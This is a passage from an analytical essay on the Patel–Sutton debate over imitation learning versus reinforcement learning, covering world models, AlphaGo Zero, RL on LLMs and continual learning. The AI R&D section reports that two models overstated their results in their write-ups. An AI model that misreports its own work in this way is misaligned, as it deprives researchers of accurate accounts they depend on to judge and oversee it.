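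LLMs don't usually fail this way, and they routinely write thousands of coherent tokens. This may be partly because people's writing includes many false starts and corrections, which teach a model how to recover. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also shows that, under certain conditions, a learner trained on log p needs no more examples for long tasks than for short ones. A milder form of the problem seems to exist, though. *Why do we need RLHF?* describes a study in which a model trained on its own generated text, with a larger model as its teacher, followed instructions better than a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

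Robotics allows a more direct comparison, because a robot arm's errors are easy to see. OpenVLA is a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces movements for an arm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports on a study in which researchers trained it further in a simulator, by supervised fine-tuning and by RL. The RL version coped better when the researchers changed the meaning of the task, for example with unfamiliar objects, or the conditions for carrying it out, for example with an unusual starting position. When they changed only how things looked, the two versions did about equally well. Demonstrations tend to miss unusual starting positions, so Ross and Bagnell's argument predicts this part of the result. Their argument does less to explain why RL should help with unfamiliar objects.

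### Is there any ground truth in text?

A model trained to predict text is rewarded for matching what the writer wrote, even when the writer was wrong. Until 1956, biology textbooks said that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when they have 46. A model that reads one of these books is rewarded for predicting "48". Patel told listeners who might object that text is not ground truth that he agreed, but that it matters more whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later.

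Sutton told Patel that an LLM has no ground truth because it predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. He said that if a user responds unexpectedly, the model "will not be surprised" and will not change. Patel asked whether next-token prediction didn't already involve making a prediction and updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is an action, what the model should say, and "not what the world will give them" in response.

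Patel and Sutton are describing different stages, pre-training and use. In pre-training, the next token is something that happened, because a person wrote it. The model's prediction can be wrong, and the more surprising the token, the larger the correction. In use, the token is the model's own action, and the model's weights stay the same whatever the user says. Patel pointed out that a model may still drop a bad approach halfway through a mathematics problem, but Sutton wanted a lasting change. So "no ground truth" is too strong for pre-training, where there is a fact about what the writer wrote. That fact doesn't settle whether the writer was right about, for example, the number of chromosomes.

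The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had described this switch from event to action three months before the interview, in *Foom & Doom 2*. Pre-training, he writes, "magically transmutes observations into behavior". A model that observes the letter "a" in some context learns to write "a" in that context. People also learn to predict what others will do by watching them, but predicting an action doesn't make them perform it. Byrnes argues that people copy others because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire always comes from the brain's own rewards. Someone is more likely to try skateboarding after seeing a person they admire take it up, and less likely if they despise that person.

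Some children keep copying useless steps after an experimenter has told them not to. This is hard to explain on Byrnes's view, though he can reply that the children want to fit in. If he is right, human imitation involves RL in a way that pre-training does not, which weakens Patel's comparison with the child who mispronounces a word. The objection doesn't affect the algebra, and it doesn't show that a model that copies without wanting to has learned nothing about the world.

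### What the orbits show

Sutton denies that LLMs have a world model, which he said "would enable you to predict what would happen". Patel thinks LLMs are clearly developing a deep representation of the world, because their training rewards them for it, and he uses them to learn about subjects from biology to history. He admits that nobody specifically trains them to model the effects of their own actions. But he says that if we deny them a world model for that reason, we are defining the term by the process that supposedly builds one and not by the capabilities it implies.

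Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model can learn from prediction alone. They simulated planets orbiting their suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, to predict each next position. It predicted accurately, even for solar systems it had never seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples, but the transformer predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

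Vafa and colleagues' wider method is to fit a model to many small invented datasets and see how it extrapolates. A model that has learned the underlying states should treat two inputs alike if they represent the same state, and usually differently if they don't. They also tried this with the board game Othello, where the models' guesses depended more on which next moves were legal than on the position on the board. Someone can continue a record of a game knowing only the legal moves, but two quite different positions can have the same legal moves.

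This is awkward for both men. The orbit model does well on Sutton's test, since it predicts what will happen and learned from the motion of simulated planets rather than from what people had said. But it does badly on Patel's, because it lacks an ability that knowledge of Newton's laws would provide. Patel's standard seems better, but it is harder to meet than he suggests. A model has to handle a new task that depends on the same facts, not just make accurate predictions or give fluent biology lessons. However, the orbit model isn't an LLM, and it had no access to textbooks that state Newton's laws.

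A newer study of the same orbits, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), is more encouraging for Patel. It examines the cause of that failure, which had persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data. The researchers had the transformer predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to the positions it read, so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it began to represent Newtonian forces. The training signal was still prediction, with no reward and no trial and error, so prediction can lead to the underlying law. But the researchers knew which law they were hoping for when they chose the limit, and a developer who trains a model on the whole internet doesn't have that knowledge. The models in both studies also had no way to push a planet and see where it went, and Sutton most wants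 a world model to predict the consequences of actions.

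## Can learning from experience be built on human text?

Patel answers "obviously yes" to the question of whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later. Developers had applied RL to pre-trained models to produce systems that won olympiad gold and wrote whole working applications, and nobody knew how to achieve this with RL alone. He compares Sutton's objection to telling someone pasteurising milk to stop heating it because people drink it cold.

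### The first reward

RL can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. Suppose a developer gives a model a hard mathematics problem, lets it make 64 attempts and rewards each correct one. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, the chance of at least one reward is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, that chance falls to about 6 in 100 million, and the developer would need roughly 16 million batches of 64 to expect a single success. Until then the model learns nothing, because every attempt scores 0 and there is no better attempt to reinforce.

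An untrained LLM has much worse odds than that. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce any particular 20-token solution about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. After pre-training, it writes in sentences and tries methods that people have used on similar problems, which may be enough to raise its success rate to 1 in 100. The training text can contain many mistakes and still help in this way, because the reward will separate the good attempts from the bad ones.

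This shows that RL needs a starting point that occasionally succeeds, but human text may not be the only way to get one. A developer could begin with very easy problems or reward partial progress. Patel does not rule this out, since he says only that "we don't know how to do that yet".

### Fossil fuels

Patel supports his claim with a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had called data the fossil fuel of AI because there is only one internet. Sutskever was warning that pre-training would run short of material. By November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he was describing 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to another age of research. Patel instead uses the comparison to argue that a fuel that runs out can still be an essential step, since nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of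 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants.

The comparison shows that a starting material can be worth using even if it will run out, but not that AI needed human text, which depends on facts about AI. Patel also doesn't mention that countries which grew rich on oil have found it hard to give up, because they built their cities, factories and car industries around it. Sutton makes a very similar complaint about LLMs.

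### Go without human games

DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo in roughly the order that LLM developers now use. One neural network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by RL, and a tree search used it to look ahead. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016.

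*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without the human games its predecessor had used. It was given only the rules and began by playing at random against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0.

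That score overstates the benefit of learning from scratch, because the new program also had a better design. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the neural network each added around 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 means winning about three games in four. They also made two fairer comparisons. In the first, they trained a network of the new design to predict expert moves in human games. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The second was with AlphaGo Master, which had the same new algorithm and design but also used human games and hand-made features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.

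Patel accepts that the later systems were better, but argues that AlphaGo was still superhuman, so the human games did it no great harm. He says human games stop helping much at enough scale. He adds that AlphaZero, a more general successor, "used much more compute than AlphaGo". *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero became superhuman within 24 hours of starting from random play.

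Patel is right that AlphaZero took more computation than AlphaGo if he means the version that beat Lee. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, place AlphaZero above that version in a chart of record-setting training runs. But he seems to be wrong if he means Master, a later version. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, estimate that Master and AlphaGo Zero each took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, over ten times as many as any earlier model, and they list no later game-playing program above that level. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that AlphaZero took 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero therefore probably took less computation than Master, the best version that had used human games.

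The roboticist Eric Jang says in a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the computation needed to learn Go from scratch by a factor of 40. Go is therefore somewhat better evidence for Sutton's view than Patel allows.

It is weak evidence about mathematics or office work, though, because Go has no first-reward problem. When a program plays itself, one side wins however badly both play, whereas a model too weak to solve any olympiad problems gets no reward from attempting them. Patel mentions another advantage in his introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. AlphaGo's search suggests a better action on every move, while simple RL on an LLM has to identify which of perhaps 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

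### Does RL add anything?

The closest LLM equivalent to AlphaGo Zero is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pre-trained model, without first fine-tuning it on human-written solutions. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model's score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model learned to write longer solutions and to go back over its steps. Its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added some worked examples when it trained the version meant for users.

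The "Zero" in the model's name is a little misleading, since the model had already read trillions of tokens, which must have included many worked solutions. That makes the result good evidence for Patel's view. At a success rate of 15.6%, 64 attempts almost always include a correct one.

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, asked whether RL creates new abilities in a model or only makes existing ones more reliable. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after RL, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with dozens or hundreds the original models caught up and often overtook them.

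For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL concentrates its attempts on what was already working, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

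Two replies followed within a few months. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially given hundreds of attempts. When they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the models trained with RL stayed ahead.

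Yue's result is less damaging than it sounds, because a student who gets a proof right once in 256 tries, and can't tell which try was right, hasn't really learned to prove it. Still, the result makes Sutton's worry more precise. The prior that makes the first reward possible may also restrict the model's search for later ones.

### Locked in

Sutton objects that starting from human text locks researchers in. He said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that people attached to existing human knowledge had favored it over learning and so played down learning. He said AlphaGo Zero had made him feel vindicated, although it "could have gone either way".

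AlphaGo, however, fits the lock-in theory poorly. The company that trained it on human games dropped them about a year and a half after the match with Lee. LLM developers have also been quick to add RL where they can check the results. If attachment to human knowledge were the main obstacle, we would expect more resistance.

Javed, Sutton's co-founder, offered a more plausible explanation in the same conversation, based on money rather than psychology. He thinks a new kind of learner will do worse than LLMs before it does better, and that large AI companies are too committed to a product to accept the period of worse performance. This explanation applies even if Patel is right about everything else, since LLMs can be a good starting point and still be expensive to abandon.

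Patel's own December 2025 essay contains some evidence for lock-in. In it, he quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the billions of dollars spent on expert-written questions and example answers with earlier expert systems, for which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. This is close to the kind of work that Sutton warned against in "The Bitter Lesson". Javed tested synthetic training data for this dependence by asking who would generate it if all the engineers went on holiday.

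### Results that nobody had written down

A model built on human text has settled a famous open question, which suggests that such text does not set a low ceiling on what models can do. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's report that month, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. No existing text contained the answer, because mathematicians had mostly been trying to prove the conjecture.

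Sutton can reply, as he did to Patel about the olympiad, that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known. In 2026 he made the same point to Sequoia Capital about Go and about Lean, a program that checks proofs, since in both the effect of each step is known in advance. He thought the field was missing a system that learns how its world works and then plans with what it has learned. His claim that no such system exists is too strong. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict what mattered for planning in Go, chess and Atari games without a built-in simulator, and planned with those predictions. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, holds up better.

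The distinction is reasonable, but human text turned out to be a good enough base for machines to do original mathematics, which few people would previously have called a minor part of intelligence.

AI research is a harder case for LLMs, since nobody can deduce from known rules whether a new training method will work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the task and already had information about the method.

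This is roughly what Sutton would predict. The models could run experiments and see the results, yet they gained little from them. However, this is one task, and competent scientists can also fail at a research problem. The result shows a weakness in how these models learn from experiments, but it doesn't show that training on text caused that weakness.

### A model from 1900

Patel, on Sutton's behalf, offered the example of an LLM trained only on text up to 1900. The example is attractive because it seems to be a clean test of discovery. If such a model came up with relativity, it could not have read about it. Researchers now build models of this kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one and compares it with others, including GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading LLM.

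It is difficult to keep later writing out of the training data. A scanned Victorian book may come with a modern preface, and one sentence about Einstein would spoil the experiment. To check for leaks, the researchers behind the 1913 model wrote questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak, while correct answers about earlier events suggest that the model has learned the history it should. The check can still miss leaks, since a model could have learned about an earlier event from a modern account of it. It also works only on models that can recall events. A small model that fails to discover relativity may just be bad at physics, so its failure would be weak evidence about what can be built on human text.

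Some researchers expect even a large LLM to fail at some kinds of scientific discovery. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) uses the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that energy is exchanged in discrete amounts, an assumption with no place in classical mechanics. The paper argues that a large enough LLM ought to manage discovery if it only required finding patterns and deducing consequences, but that Planck changed the set of possible explanations. It also cites a similar argument by Zahavy about Einstein and general relativity, that LLMs use the language of physics without the bodily experience that gives it meaning. Zahavy's argument is close to Sutton's view, though it is hard to see what bodily experience Planck had of discrete energy.

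*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) suggests a different problem, using a mathematical model. It defines a discovery as any true statement missing from the training data. Under the assumptions of an earlier theory of why LLMs state falsehoods, no learning algorithm could make a discovery. The paper relaxes those assumptions by supposing that there is a small frontier of promising conjectures, with a vast expanse of falsehoods beyond it. It then derives a limit on how much discovery a model can produce relative to its false statements on that frontier. A model that guesses beyond its training text will sometimes be wrong, and something other than the text has to separate the true guesses from the false ones. Physicists used experiments and observations of eclipses for this. A model limited to the text available in 1900 would have neither, so testing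 such a model is unfair to Patel, who wants to start with text and add experience afterwards.

### Learning after release

The experience discussed so far is arranged by developers before they release a model, but Patel's December essay gives an example of what they can't arrange. A biologist told him that her work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that someone could easily train a model for it. But every laboratory prepares its slides a little differently, and a job has hundreds of such tasks. Patel argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each task they do.

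Patel had made this complaint before he met Sutton. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small LLM tools to help produce his show. He said it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models because they lacked certain abilities.

In his October reply, Patel suggests two remedies. The first extends in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the text in its input while its weights stay the same. He notes that this ability emerged on its own when developers trained models on long sequences. He thinks it might extend to weeks of work if information could flow past the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. The second remedy is to make fine-tuning a tool the model can call. RL would reward the model for teaching itself well, so it would learn what to study and how. Researchers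 had told him that the simplest approach, fine-tuning on everything the model observes, doesn't work very well.

The closest test of the second remedy predates Patel's reply. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (June 2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write its own study notes, fine-tune on them, and then answer questions without seeing the passage. They used RL to reward notes that led to better answers. The model got 32.7% of the questions right before studying and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone, which supports what Patel had heard. Fine-tuning on notes it wrote before RL raised the score to 39.7%, and on notes it wrote after RL, to 47.0%. Notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 led to a slightly lower score than the notes written after RL.

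That result supports Patel's idea. But as the model studied new passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the update that stores a new fact also changes weights that older knowledge depends on. This would be a serious problem for a model that had to keep learning on the job, as an employee does.

Companies have found a partial way around this. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Javed cited the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor as a real example of continual learning in use. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates the model on a large batch of it, which does less damage than updating on one example at a time. But everyone gets the same update, and Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

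Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has learned as it learns new things, "totally curable". In the first part of his cure, the system learns a separate learning rate for each weight, so that most weights barely move with each new example. In the second, it keeps adding units with random weights and keeps those that become useful in training. Sutton and colleagues at Alberta tested the second part in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They found that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new over a long series of tasks, and that regularly replacing a few little-used units prevents this. The result is impressive, but it addresses a different problem from forgetting, so the evidence for the complete cure is weaker than Sutton's confidence suggests.

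Oak Lab's position is still closer to Patel's than one would expect from the 2025 interview, in which Sutton called language "just a small veneer on the surface". By 2026 he estimated that language was 20% or a quarter of intelligence and called LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough. He even expects future robots to start as copies of an experienced one, because making each learn from scratch would be wasteful. But he rejects models whose weights never change after release. He doesn't consider notes and longer contexts enough, because the concepts an LLM uses came from changes to its weights, and he wants that process to continue.

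Javed's claim that developers can't simply convert existing models follows from the proposed solution, because a network trained in the usual way has learned its weights but not how fast each of them should change. A new model could still learn partly from human text. Patel's third claim therefore combines two separate claims. Javed accepts that human text is a good place to start, but not that today's LLMs are.

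By December 2025, Patel had become more cautious about the second. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build it. One commenter replied that these researchers would only need to speed up ordinary research, so that ten years of progress might take two or three.
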